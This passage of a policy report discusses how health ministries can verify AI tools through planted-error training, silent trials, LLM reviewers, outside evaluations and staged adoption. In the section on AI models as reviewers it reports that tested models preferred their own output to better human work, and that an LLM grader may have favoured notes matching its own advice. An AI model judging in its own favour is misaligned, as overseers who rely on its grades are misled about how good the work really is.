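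The course in Sierra Leone was more basic. *Foundational digital literacy training for frontline immunization officers* (Ekong, Sesay and colleagues, 2025) describes four days of hands-on lessons in using a computer, finding files, working online and fixing simple faults, with videos narrated in Krio, a widely spoken local language. The officers needed these skills to use an electronic vaccine stock system. On a 30-question test of basic computer skills, the number scoring at least 21 rose from 8 to 103 of 139. These counts are safer to use than the percentages in the paper's abstract, which do not match them. Twelve officers still scored 15 or less, and a ministry would have to identify such staff before asking them to supervise an AI system.

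None of these results shows that the gains last without support. The Ghanaian retest came longest after the classroom course, but shortly after a year of coaching had ended. Ekong and colleagues cite evidence that knowledge fades substantially after training, which is why they added monthly coaching and a WhatsApp help desk. None of the courses asked anyone to review an AI output, so higher scores suggest that staff can do the necessary calculations but do not show that they will notice when a recommendation is wrong.

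### A course built around planted errors

The evidence points towards a short course in which staff repeatedly review realistic outputs, some wrong, and learn immediately which errors they missed. The table gives examples based on problems ministries are likely to meet. It includes both wrong advice and missing alerts because practice in spotting one may not help staff spot the other.

| AI output | Planted error | What should give it away |
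|---|---|---|
| A forecast of falling malaria cases | Five clinics sent no report | The number of reports received |
| A stock dashboard with no alerts | A clinic has had no medicine for two months | Its stock and consumption are both zero |
| An X-ray that CAD has cleared | The patient has laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis | Weeks of cough and weight loss in the notes |
| An LLM's treatment advice with a citation | The guideline does not support the advice | The guideline itself |
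| A list of patients likely to stop treatment | Most attend one clinic with unentered forms | Recent pharmacy records |

The exercises should use the ministry's own past data, with patients' names removed, and run on a separate copy of the system so that a planted error can never reach a real order. An analyst can plant errors by altering a few outputs whose outcomes are already known. Real mistakes that staff made in the past are even better, since nobody can object that they are unrealistic.

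Most of the outputs used in training should be right, because people may learn to reject everything if half are wrong, as in the Pakistani trials. Suppose an officer reviews 40 forecasts, six of them faulty. If she rejects all 40, she catches every error but also rejects 34 good forecasts. If she corrects four faulty forecasts and spoils two good ones, she has corrected 67% of the errors and spoiled 6% of the good forecasts. These two shares determine whether her review improves on the AI's accuracy.

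Six planted errors are too few to judge one officer, but 20 officers would face 120 between them, enough to see whether the group misses one kind far more often than another. The trainer can then spend the next session on the kind they miss most.

Staff should take a similar test three, six and twelve months later, with new errors each time so they cannot rely on memory. Repeat testing matters more as AI improves, because staff see fewer real errors at work and get less practice spotting them. The ministry also needs regular courses for newcomers, since trained staff will keep leaving.

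All this takes time, which managers have to set aside. The doctors in Pakistan spent about ten minutes on each case. At that pace, a Sierra Leonean district manager would need 500 hours to review the roughly 3,000 figures in one quarterly medicine plan, and no amount of training would make that feasible. She could review 24 of them properly in half a day if her supervisor cancelled some of her other work and the ministry decided which 24 to check. Her job description should also state which errors she is responsible for catching, so that she doesn't assume staff in the clinics or the capital will find them.

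A ministry that cannot train everyone at once can test whether the course works before offering it to everyone. It could train a random half of its districts first, then test officers from all the districts on the same planted errors before training the rest. If the trained officers catch many more errors without rejecting more good forecasts, the ministry has a reason to pay for the second round. If they do no better, it should change the course or spend the money on another safeguard.

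## Can software, other AI models or outside bodies do the checking?

Even well-trained ministry staff will not have time to check everything, so it makes sense for software to do the most repetitive checks. If a clinic usually reports 20 to 90 malaria cases a month and a clerk types 500 instead of 50, an automatic range limit can flag the entry at once. The ministry can also set limits on an AI system's recommendations, for example by holding back any delivery more than twice the size of the largest one the clinic has ever received.

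A range limit would miss 56 typed instead of 50. It would also flag a true figure of 180 during an outbreak, so a person still has to check the flags. Tighter limits produce more flags. If 300 clinics each report 40 figures a month, the ministry receives 12,000 figures. With limits two standard deviations either side of each clinic's average, about 550 correct figures would fall outside them by chance. With three standard deviations, about 32 would. Both numbers assume the figures follow a bell curve. Disease counts usually have more extreme values, so a ministry should expect more flags.

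Simple rules can still do a lot to help clinicians follow guidelines. Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic group that uses AI Consult, first built decision trees into its patient records to remind clinicians how to treat some common conditions. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), adherence to guidelines rose within a year from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, although other quality-improvement work contributed. When Penda later tested its LLM assistant, alerts about gaps in patients' histories appeared so often that the team had to loosen the rule. Clinicians may start to ignore alerts that appear too often, so somebody has to keep adjusting the alerts.

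### Silent trials

In a silent trial, an AI system runs on real cases as they arrive, but the staff treating the patients never see its outputs. Researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children used one to test a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants' swollen kidneys have a blockage that will need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports how the model performed at each stage.

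| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older images kept out of training | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| The same images after the team corrected their format | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial the model flagged every kidney, so its perfect sensitivity was worthless. The team suspected that the patients had changed, because the new ones were younger and more of the blockages were on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and performance recovered when the team converted the new images to JPEG. The trial exposed the failure within five months and without harming anyone, but finding the cause took people who understood both the patients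 and the data.

*DEPLOYR*, a paper describing software for installing models in patient record systems, explains that silent trials can also reveal a faulty choice of training data. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict who will stop HIV treatment, but leaves out patients who later moved to another clinic. Because nobody knows on the day of a visit who will move, the model will also have to make predictions for patients unlike any it learned from. A test on the old records would not show how badly it does on them.

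The method suits systems that make many predictions whose outcomes staff already record. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model that predicts how long children with heart disease will stay, and stored its predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months without showing them to clinicians (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*). The hospital knew each child's actual length of stay at discharge. A tuberculosis programme can't tell whether its software is right about the people it clears unless it tests some of them. Uganda's fever pilot also hid the AI's answers, but compared them only with the health workers' answers.

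A ministry should also check the logs to confirm that the outputs stayed hidden from clinicians. In a randomised trial at Penda, a configuration error briefly gave AI Consult to some clinicians who were meant to work without it (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). According to the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, there is no formal guidance on silent trials in health care, so the ministry has to choose its own pass mark, preferably before it sees any results.

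A silent trial measures how often the AI is right but cannot show what staff will do with its advice. Clinicians used the first version of AI Consult in only about 60% of visits, and Penda found many cases where they did not act on correct advice.

### Planting cases in routine work

Test cases with known answers can measure both the AI and the people who review it. To test the AI, an analyst adds stored cases to the day's work, such as 100 X-rays with sputum results, and compares the AI's scores with those results. To test the reviewers, she adds outputs she knows are wrong, such as a forecast that treats five missing reports as five clinics without malaria, and counts how many the reviewers catch. Cases hidden in ordinary work give a better idea of what staff normally catch than cases in a training course, where staff expect to find errors.

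The results also allow an estimate of how many real errors nobody has noticed. Suppose an analyst plants 30 faulty forecasts over three months. Reviewers catch 24 of them, or 80%, and find 40 real errors in the same period. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about

40 ÷ 0.80 = 50 real errors,

so the reviewers missed ten. With only 30 planted cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%, which puts the number of missed errors between 4 and 24. If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the estimate will be too low.

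Some of the planted cases must be sound. In *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026), a chemist proposes testing an AI model with two versions of a case that are identical except for one wrong fact. The same design works for people. A reviewer who rejects only the faulty version of a forecast has found the error, while one who rejects both versions may distrust forecasts in general.

Planting test cases in a live service carries its own risk, so somebody must keep a list of them and remove every one before a warehouse packs medicine or a clinic calls a patient. Forecasts and stored X-rays are suitable because there is time to remove them, but urgent messages to nurses are not, because a false one could delay help for a real mother. Staff should know that tests take place, and the ministry will learn more if it reports results by office and does not punish individuals for missing planted cases.

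### AI models as reviewers

Current AI models are an attractive substitute for scarce analysts. AI has reached gold-medal level at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, *Humanity's First Exam*, 2026), so it can easily write a program that calculates a confidence interval. A model can also explain positive predictive value to a programme manager in her own language, recalculate the tables in a supplier's report, or write a program that searches for near-copies of patients in training and test data. A careful analyst who can describe what she wants can now do many of the data checks that used to need a programmer.

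Checking by an LLM is also cheap. In the randomised trial at Penda, the LLM cost an average of $0.04 per patient. If reviewing one answer cost the same, checking one question from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers every working day would cost about $600,000 a year. The estimate for human experts was more than $13 million.

Reliability is the first difficulty. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated runs and close variants of a question. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so models should do better on ordinary questions. But one correct answer from an AI reviewer doesn't tell an analyst whether it will be correct next month.

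Spreadsheet work is closer to what a ministry needs. In one benchmark, models must find and combine figures in real spreadsheets and reports, for example to calculate what California's public health insurance programme spends on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That is impressive but too inconsistent for a monthly check that nobody else reviews.

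A ministry can avoid much of this inconsistency by asking the model to write a program for the check instead of asking it to do the check each month. A short program that compares the clinics in DHIS2 with those in the AI's input table does the same thing every time. The analyst can test it on a small table from which she has deleted three clinics, and she needs to retest it only when the program or the data format changes.

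Images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The images were everyday scenes, so the result does not show how well models read X-rays. It is still a good reason to give a model the numbers behind a control chart rather than a picture of the chart.

How the analyst words the request also matters. Lavinda gave the free version of ChatGPT five chemistry reports, each with a planted error. It found three of the errors when she asked it to evaluate the results, and the other two after she added that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. It also raised speculative concerns about a report that had no error. In one case it identified the wrong units but kept a conclusion that depended on them. Lavinda tried each report in only one conversation and judged the answers herself, so the counts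 are weak evidence about other models. Her test does show what to measure in an AI reviewer: whether it finds the error, whether it fixes it properly, and how often it flags problems in sound work.

Models may also favour work that resembles their own. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. A ministry should therefore not use the model behind an assistant to decide whether the assistant or the nurse was right.

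Korom and colleagues had both doctors and AI models grade visits to Penda's clinics in Kenya, with and without AI Consult, a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Doctors found 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 22% and 19% fewer. GPT-4.1 may have given better grades to notes that followed advice it would have given itself, or it may have applied the grading rules more consistently than tired doctors. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, so it would be unwise to use the larger figures without a sample of doctors' grades for comparison.

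### When two reviewers miss the same error

Using two models to check for errors can reduce the number missed. If each misses 10% of errors, together they will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, only if their mistakes are independent, meaning that the second model is no more likely to miss an error because the first one missed it.

Take 1,000 errors in a medicine plan. Suppose that 50 of them come from facts that are not in any database, such as a clinic that closed last week. Both models miss all 50. Each also misses 50 of the other 950, independently, so each misses 100 altogether, or 10%. Among the 950, both miss about

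950 × (50 ÷ 950)² = 2.6 errors.

Together they miss about 53 errors, more than five times as many as the simple calculation predicts.

| How the misses overlap | Missed by two reviewers | Missed by three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 10 | 1 |
| 50 errors that all of them miss, the rest independent | 53 | 50 |
| Exactly the same errors | 100 | 100 |

Adding a third model or more hardly helps, because none of them has the missing fact. A phone call to the district could catch many of those 50 errors, even if the officer who answers doesn't know what a confidence interval is.

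Using more models as reviewers also produces more false alarms. If two models each wrongly flag 5% of correct recommendations, and their mistakes are independent, staff who look at everything that either model flags would have to review almost 10% of correct recommendations.

Models from different companies can share errors for other reasons, such as similar training data. *CogGym* (2026) compared AI models with people on published psychology experiments, and found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match human judgements well or badly on the same experiments. The two models sometimes differed widely, but switching from one company's model to another's seemed unlikely to close the gap with people. This is only indirect evidence, because matching people in a psychology experiment is a different task from finding a faulty drug forecast. Still, anyone who multiplies 10% by 10%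 should have to show that the models' errors are independent. The warning light in the Pakistani trial helped doctors, but the three models whose ratings it combined could have made the same mistakes.

A ministry can use its planted errors to measure how often two checkers miss the same ones. If two models each miss ten of 100 errors and eight of those are the same, the second model catches only two that the first missed. Pairing a model with a district officer may work better than pairing two models, even if the officer misses 30 errors, as long as few of them are errors the model also misses.

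### What outside bodies can offer

WHO has gone furthest with CAD. It publishes its product reviews for any country to use, but its recommendation of the technology is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence, according to *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa*. The paper also cites a pooled analysis of five African studies, which found 87% sensitivity and 74% specificity. All five studies had a high risk of bias, and the analysis could not assess the effect of HIV, which matters a great deal in southern Africa. A ministry can therefore use WHO's reviews as a good shortlist of products, but it still has much of the testing to do.

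National regulators decide whether a company may sell a product, and many poorer countries look to the decisions of richer ones. But a ministry cannot conclude from approval abroad alone that a device benefits patients. HealthDay (2026) reports that, of 1,357 AI medical devices the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025, researchers found only three that had been through a study of clinical effectiveness. Only 2.5% were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time. The others may well be accurate, even if no one has tested whether they benefit patients.

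Regulators in poorer countries have less capacity to make up the difference. A writer for ICTworks, a website about technology in development, thinks WHO's guidance on regulating health AI is about the most these regulators can currently enforce. In *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026), 21 AI researchers and entrepreneurs from 13 countries described a shortage of local expertise and too much reliance on foreign experts. One said the usefulness of a system with 99% accuracy was "just not that much". All of them came from projects with the same Canadian funder and none was interviewed as a regulator, so these are developers' views.

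Regional bodies could spare 50 countries from repeating the same checks. Francisca Mutapi, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, argues in Semafor that the African Medicines Agency and Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, provide a foundation for governing health AI. She also warns that AI diagnostics are arriving faster than the rules for them. A body with a mandate to govern AI may not have reviewed a particular product, so a ministry should ask each body whether it has tested the version on offer, on whose patients, and whether it will share the full report.

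The ministry should put the same questions to HealthAI, a Geneva organisation that runs a network of health regulators, and to EVAH, which funds evaluations of health AI. A regulators' network is most useful for passing on warnings, because a fault that appears in one country will often exist wherever the same version runs. A fund can pay for a study that is too expensive for one ministry. The ministry still has to decide how to respond to a warning or a study.

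Universities can do the most detailed checking, and they can be blunt because they do not sell the product. A university laboratory found the flaw in Salta's pregnancy predictions. In Kenya, a research programme of the Kenya Medical Research Institute and Wellcome led the randomised trial at Penda with two British universities. But this kind of work is slow. The trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and its results did not appear until June 2026, by which time a supplier could have replaced the model more than once.

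### What a supplier's own study can establish

Penda and OpenAI staff wrote most of the earlier study of AI Consult, with one author from Nairobi County. It covered 39,849 visits, and independent doctors graded a sample of the notes. A study like this can show that the software runs in real clinics, that clinicians use it, and how the team got them to. This one also reports false starts with unusual openness, including a fault that made each dismissed alert trigger another, which an outsider would probably never have learned about.

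The reported "13% fewer treatment errors" is a relative reduction. The study also reports that the tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, or about 7.2 per 100. If 7.2 is 13% of the original rate, errors fell from about 55 per 100 visits to about 48. The 13% figure is accurate, but it doesn't show that nearly half of the visits still had a treatment error by the doctors' standards.

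The choice of outcome also matters, because an assistant that reminds clinicians what to write can improve the notes more than the care. The doctors graded written notes. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the later trial, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians assigned at random, the notes again clearly improved, with better written diagnoses and treatment plans, but the researchers could not show that treatment failed less often.

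Who judges safety can matter even more. Penda's staff audited 100 randomly chosen cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could assess. Yet the doctors who reviewed visits from later the same year for Agweyu and colleagues found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. At that rate, only about one in 3,000 audits of 99 cases would include no harmful advice, so chance does not explain the difference. The tool may have changed between the two reviews, or the two groups may have meant different things by "harmful". A ministry that received only the supplier's audit would have no way to know that the tool's safety was in question.

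All of this can happen without bad faith. Suppliers know their product best and should test it first. But they choose the clinics, the outcome to measure and when to publish, and a ministry rarely hears about the pilots that went badly. Outside involvement can also be partial. Three Penda staff who wrote the first study also co-wrote the trial, which could not have happened without their cooperation.

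### Which checks can countries share?

Large trials are the checks most clearly worth sharing between countries. The Penda trial showed that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. No small ministry can run a trial that size for every tool, and it would be wasteful for ten of them to try. Other checks depend on each country's own patients, data and staff.

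| Question | What work elsewhere can settle | What the ministry still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Was the original accuracy test sound? | Whether the training and test data overlapped | Confirm that it is buying the same version |
| Does an update change the scores? | Whether scores shift on a shared set of X-rays | Adjust its own threshold |
| Do patients benefit? | Whether they did in a large trial | Judge whether its clinics can act on the advice |
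| Does the system have a dangerous fault? | That the fault exists | Find the affected clinics and patients |
| Are the input data accurate? | How to check them | Recount its own registers and trace its own patients |
| Do reviewers catch errors? | Which planted cases are useful | Test its own staff |
| Should the system stop? | What others used as warning signs | Decide, and answer for the decision |

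Accuracy falls somewhere in between. *Whether, or under what conditions?* describes a hepatitis B tool that worked well in the Nigerian population whose data the developers had used, but much less well in Australia. African ministries more often face the reverse situation, with a tool built on data from a richer country. A ministry has reason to test a tool locally if it did well elsewhere, and may have reason to skip the test if it did badly.

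Whether a tool fits local services is easy to overlook because published studies rarely describe in detail what their clinics already had. Penda is a private urban network with good supplies, laboratories and internet connections. Agweyu and colleagues warn that results will differ where these are missing. If AI Consult recommends a blood test that a rural clinic cannot do, even excellent advice will not help. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, a study of the same tool, therefore advises checking electricity, computers and connectivity first, and making sure that clinics already record symptoms, vital signs, test results and prescriptions digitally. A district officer can check most of this by visiting the clinic with a checklist.

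### Commissioning and reading an evaluation

A ministry that pays someone else to evaluate a system still has to specify the work, because a request as vague as "an assessment of accuracy" will produce a vague report. The ministry should settle the following points before the evaluators start, and look for them when it reads a study that others have paid for.

1. The exact version, threshold and language. A result for one may not apply to another.
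2. The people in the test, including those who dropped out or never had a reference test. The evaluators should report results separately for groups that the system might serve badly, such as women, children or people who move between clinics.
3. The standard of comparison. A laboratory result can establish accuracy, while agreement with a nurse cannot.
4. The worst results as well as the average. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that 99% agreement with guidelines at Penda obscured the harmful advice, of which 46% concerned inappropriate medicines.
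5. The effect on the clinic. ICTworks recommends asking for consultation times and referral rates, since a more accurate model can still slow a clinic down. In the Penda trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes with or without the tool.
6. The right to publish. The evaluators should be able to report a bad result without the supplier's permission, and the ministry should receive the data behind it.

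The person who reads the report needs about as much statistical skill as a tuberculosis programme manager who can choose a threshold. She has to notice when two numbers seem to disagree, but she doesn't have to be able to run the analysis. The Penda trial's results are a good test of this skill. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and in 2.0% of the others, which makes the tool look slightly harmful, but the researchers estimate that it reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

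The estimate adjusts for large differences between clinics and clinicians. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but under 9% of those in the comparison group. If failures were more common at clinics like that, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. Both figures are correct, so an opponent of the tool could quote the raw 2.2% and a salesman the adjusted 23%. Someone in the ministry has to be able to explain to the minister that the trial is consistent with a modest benefit or none.

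## Should a ministry use AI that it cannot yet check?

Companies and donors are offering AI to ministries that do not yet have the staff to validate it. These ministries can wait until they have the staff, adopt the AI anyway, or start with what their current staff can check. Each choice has serious defenders, most of whom stand to gain or lose from what ministries decide.

### Build the foundations first

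Living Goods, a Kenya-based organisation that helps governments run community health services, and the aid charity CARE argue that before governments expand AI, they need accurate data, systems that can exchange it, rules on privacy and accountability, trained staff, and money for maintenance. Nkosi describes their case in *Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI* (2026). They accept that AI can help health workers, but argue that better supervision and reliable medicine supplies would often achieve more. In Bridgespan's *How Living Goods Took a Strategic Approach to AI* (2026), Living Goods' chief executive also says that AI cannot fix a broken system.

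Their best evidence is the state of the AI projects already under way. Nate Miller and his colleagues surveyed 28 non-governmental organisations that run community health worker programmes in 18 countries. They found that 61% were piloting AI, but only one reported meaningful integration with a national health system. No government solely owned any of the projects, and 19% had no government involvement. Miller also mapped 38 such programmes and found that two-thirds had published no evidence or only their own reports. He argues that poor results often go unnoticed because organisations count the launch of a pilot as success.

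The rules also have gaps. Agweyu and colleagues report that Kenya's medical device regulator did not review AI Consult, the LLM assistant at Penda Health's clinics, because it decided the tool was outside its remit. An ethics committee and two counties approved the trial of the tool.

Living Goods and CARE do not oppose AI. Living Goods is piloting an app that uses AI to set priorities for supervisors of community health workers, and Surgo Health (2026) announced an AI pilot with CARE in the Philippines. Living Goods and CARE could also receive some of the money they want donors to spend on foundations.

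The difficulty with their position is knowing when the foundations are good enough. Nkosi cites an assessment of 32 African countries that found the workforce to be the weakest part of their digital health systems. A ministry that waits until it has filled every post may wait for decades. Meanwhile, its nurses can ask an ordinary chatbot for advice on their own phones, and the ministry will have no record of the answers.

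### Adopt now, because delay also costs lives

The Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments, thinks officials count the harm that new technology might do but overlook the harm that continues while they wait. In *The Risk of Standing Still* (2026), it reports that eight million people a year in low- and middle-income countries die from conditions that timely, good care could treat. Kenya has 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people, so an X-ray there may go unread without AI.

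The institute still wants independent oversight, approval rules that depend on the risk, and close monitoring after launch. It disagrees with Living Goods mainly about order, since it would deploy suitable tools while the foundations are still being built.

The backers of Horizon1000, the programme for 1,000 African clinics, make a similar case. Bill Gates calculates that Rwanda would need 180 years to close its shortage of health workers at the current pace (Lichtenberg's *Gates Foundation, OpenAI unveil $50 million ‘Horizon 1000’ initiative*, 2026). In Rwanda in July, Gates said AI would otherwise benefit mainly rich countries, which he called "a great injustice" (allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap*, 2026).

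OpenAI has a commercial interest, because clinics that adopt its models may become paying customers. The Gates Foundation has staked money and its reputation on the programme. The Tony Blair Institute thanks a health minister and people from venture capital organisations, a software company and Britain's medicines regulator for their comments, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse its conclusions.

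The weak point in the argument is that eight million deaths is the size of the whole problem, not the number a particular tool would prevent. Delaying a tool causes deaths only if the tool would have prevented some. Trials that follow patients are the best way to find out whether it would, but there are very few of them.

### What trials have found about patients

The main trial, at Penda Health, found no clear difference in treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving, from 2% of patients to 1%. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with plausible effects ranging from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit and a large increase in failures are therefore both unlikely.

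A small effect could still matter nationally. Imagine a country with 1,000 clinics, each with 40 AI-assisted visits a day for 250 days a year:

1,000 × 40 × 250 = 10 million visits.

If the trial's estimate held there, the tool would prevent 50,000 treatment failures a year, with a range from 130,000 fewer failures to 10,000 more. Most of these would probably not be deaths, since the trial also counted patients who came back with unresolved symptoms and recorded only six deaths. The researchers linked none of the deaths or hospital admissions to the tool, but they warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

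Lower spending on antibiotics may also offset part of the tool's cost. Antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient, while the LLM cost 4 cents, not counting computers, connections, support and supervision.

Clinics without Penda's laboratories and supplies may benefit less. But Penda already audits its clinicians' work, so clinics with worse care may have more room to improve.

A study in Nigeria gives another reason for caution. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked health workers at two outpatient clinics to draft a care plan for each patient, which they could then revise after reading an LLM's comments. Doctors at the clinics examined the same patients and judged the plans without knowing which ones the LLM had influenced.

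The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescribing for more than half the patients. Academic doctors who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Unnecessary testing fell for malaria but rose for urinary tract infections.

The Nigerian study compared care plans but did not measure whether patients recovered, and its two clinics are too few to represent the country. Still, it suggests that reviewers who see only the notes, as in the Penda trial, can overestimate how much care has improved.

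Evidence from South Asia is less directly about patients' health. In Gavi's *How adaptive AI is helping stretched health systems do more with less*, a writer from Causal Foundry, which is building AI into Kenya's community health system, describes an Indian study of 23,000 women who received recorded health messages during pregnancy. Software chose which women should also get a call from a person, and 31% fewer women stopped listening. This result is useful, but it does not show that more mothers or babies survived.

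Such gaps are typical. Vota (2026) reports in *$60 Million to Evaluate AI Decision Support Tools for Frontline Health Workers* that only four of 86 randomised trials of health AI between 2018 and 2023 took place in low- and middle-income countries. The case for quickly adopting LLM assistants rests on a plausible small benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated.

### Adopt in stages

A third approach is to expand each tool only as far as somebody has checked it. EVAH, the fund for evaluating health AI, works roughly this way. It offers up to $1 million for three- to 12-month studies of safety, use and early costs, and up to $3 million for one- to two-year studies of health outcomes. CARE's pilot in the Philippines will also test whether the system is usable before expanding to about 1,000 health workers.

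In the Penda trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. In Toronto, a silent trial exposed the kidney model's failure before it could affect a child's treatment. These cases show that early checks can work, but nobody seems to have compared ministries that adopted AI in stages with those that did not.

Some supporters of this position also have a stake in it. Researchers and evaluators get work from it, and the Gates Foundation helps pay for EVAH as well as Horizon1000 and the Penda trial.

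Supporters of fast adoption can fairly object that a first stage often becomes permanent. Of the 38 programmes Miller mapped, 68% were active pilots. Supporters of building foundations first can object that a ministry under donor pressure may declare a stage complete with little checking. To guard against both risks, before each stage begins the ministry should publish a pass mark and a date for each decision.

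### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about care without AI. The Tony Blair Institute assumes a clinic where nobody can read an X-ray. Software that misses one in five tuberculosis cases could still find many that this clinic would miss. Living Goods worries about a clinic with no medicines or supervision, where even a correct diagnosis may not lead to treatment. Both kinds of clinic exist, often in the same country.

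A ministry has to measure both the risks of AI and the risks of present care before it can compare them. A ministry that cannot check an AI system may also have little idea how often its nurses miss pneumonia. The institute's approach therefore depends on some of the data that Living Goods wants governments to build first.

Whether staff will notice an error in time to correct it also matters, and the institute considers this when it rates a tool's risk. A clinic that runs out of malaria medicine notices within weeks, and the district may be able to move stock from elsewhere. If the software clears a person who has tuberculosis, that person goes home, and the clinic may not see them again for months.

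Clinicians see an LLM's bad advice immediately, but they may not recognise it as bad. In the Penda trial, doctors reviewed 1,000 of the LLM's most urgent alerts and judged 918 of them fully or mostly safe and appropriate. They considered the clinicians' response justified in only 284 cases. Clinicians who respond badly to good advice may not reliably catch bad advice either, such as the 42 alerts that the doctors judged unsafe or inappropriate.

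People also disagree about whether staff learn to check AI by using it. Annie Hartley, who leads a research laboratory on global health technology, told TechCabal (2026) that local teams become more vigilant when imported systems get African conditions wrong. That can happen if staff find out about the mistakes. The engineering students in the spacecraft experiment became more watchful after seeing the assistant fail, but only for the same kind of failure. If nobody follows up the patients, staff may see months of apparently good advice and learn to trust it. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that long reliance on an LLM could weaken clinicians' own reasoning.

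A ministry may find it hard to withdraw a tool once clinics depend on it. The Nigerian health workers were very satisfied with advice that brought little measurable improvement, so a minister who removed such a tool could face protests from staff. Funding may also end while clinics still depend on the tool. *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Horizon1000's $50 million covers two years.

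At 4 cents a visit, the LLM would cost the imaginary country $400,000 a year for 10 million visits. After a donor left, a ministry could keep paying for the LLM but stop paying the people who review its advice. Donors and ministries should therefore fund the tool and the review team from the same budget line, so that neither can continue without the other.

### How much review can a ministry afford?

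If the ministry in the imaginary country reviewed every AI-assisted visit for five minutes, it would need about 833,000 hours a year, or roughly 490 full-time staff. Reviewing 1% is much more realistic:

100,000 visits × 5 minutes ÷ 60 = about 8,300 hours.

At 1,700 working hours a year each, that is five full-time staff. Gates's 180 years is how long it would take to train enough people to treat patients. Finding five experienced clinicians to review their work would take months, or perhaps a year or two, but those five would no longer be treating patients.

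Reviewing 1% of visits measures errors but prevents very few of them. If one in every 1,000 visits involved a serious AI error, 10 million visits a year would produce 10,000 such errors, and reviewers would see about 100. The benefit comes from noticing a pattern in those 100, such as wrong doses for infants, and correcting it everywhere.

The ministry can start with a much smaller random sample to judge whether a tool is safe enough to expand. If 300 cases contain no serious errors, this suggests with 95% confidence that the true serious-error rate is below 1%, using the rule that the upper limit is about 3 divided by *n*, the number of cases. If the rate were exactly 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no serious errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049).

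This assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If tests with planted errors show that they catch only half, 300 apparently clean cases suggest a serious error rate below 2%. If they catch every error and find one among the 300 cases, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

Each patient group in each language needs its own 300 cases. If only 30 of the 300 patients are infants, the AI could make no errors on those 30 and still have a true error rate of nearly 10% for infants. The same is true of a language with few cases. With four languages and three patient groups, the ministry would need 12 samples, or 3,600 cases. At five minutes per case, one reviewer could finish them in about two months.

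A serious-error rate below 1% may be acceptable in a few clinics but not in 1,000. The next table shows how many cases a ministry would need to check, without finding a serious error, for the plausible number of such errors to be at most 1,000 a year, whatever the size of the programme. The limit of 1,000 errors is invented for illustration.

| Clinics | Visits a year | Clean cases needed | Upper limit on the error rate | Review time |
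|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 100 | 1 million | 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 30,000 | 0.01% | 2,500 hours |

So ten times as many clinics require ten times as many cases without a serious error. Even the 30,000 cases in the last row could be reviewed in a reasonable time, but the requirement may not be achievable, because few clinical tools or clinicians would handle that many without a serious error.

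At that point the ministry needs the Tony Blair Institute's comparison. It can review visits at clinics with and without the tool and count the serious errors in the care that patients actually received. If the rate is 4% without the tool and 2% with it, reviewing about 1,140 visits in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reviewing both groups would take around 190 hours, or more if the errors are concentrated in a few clinics. Because notes can mislead, a doctor should also re-examine some of the patients.

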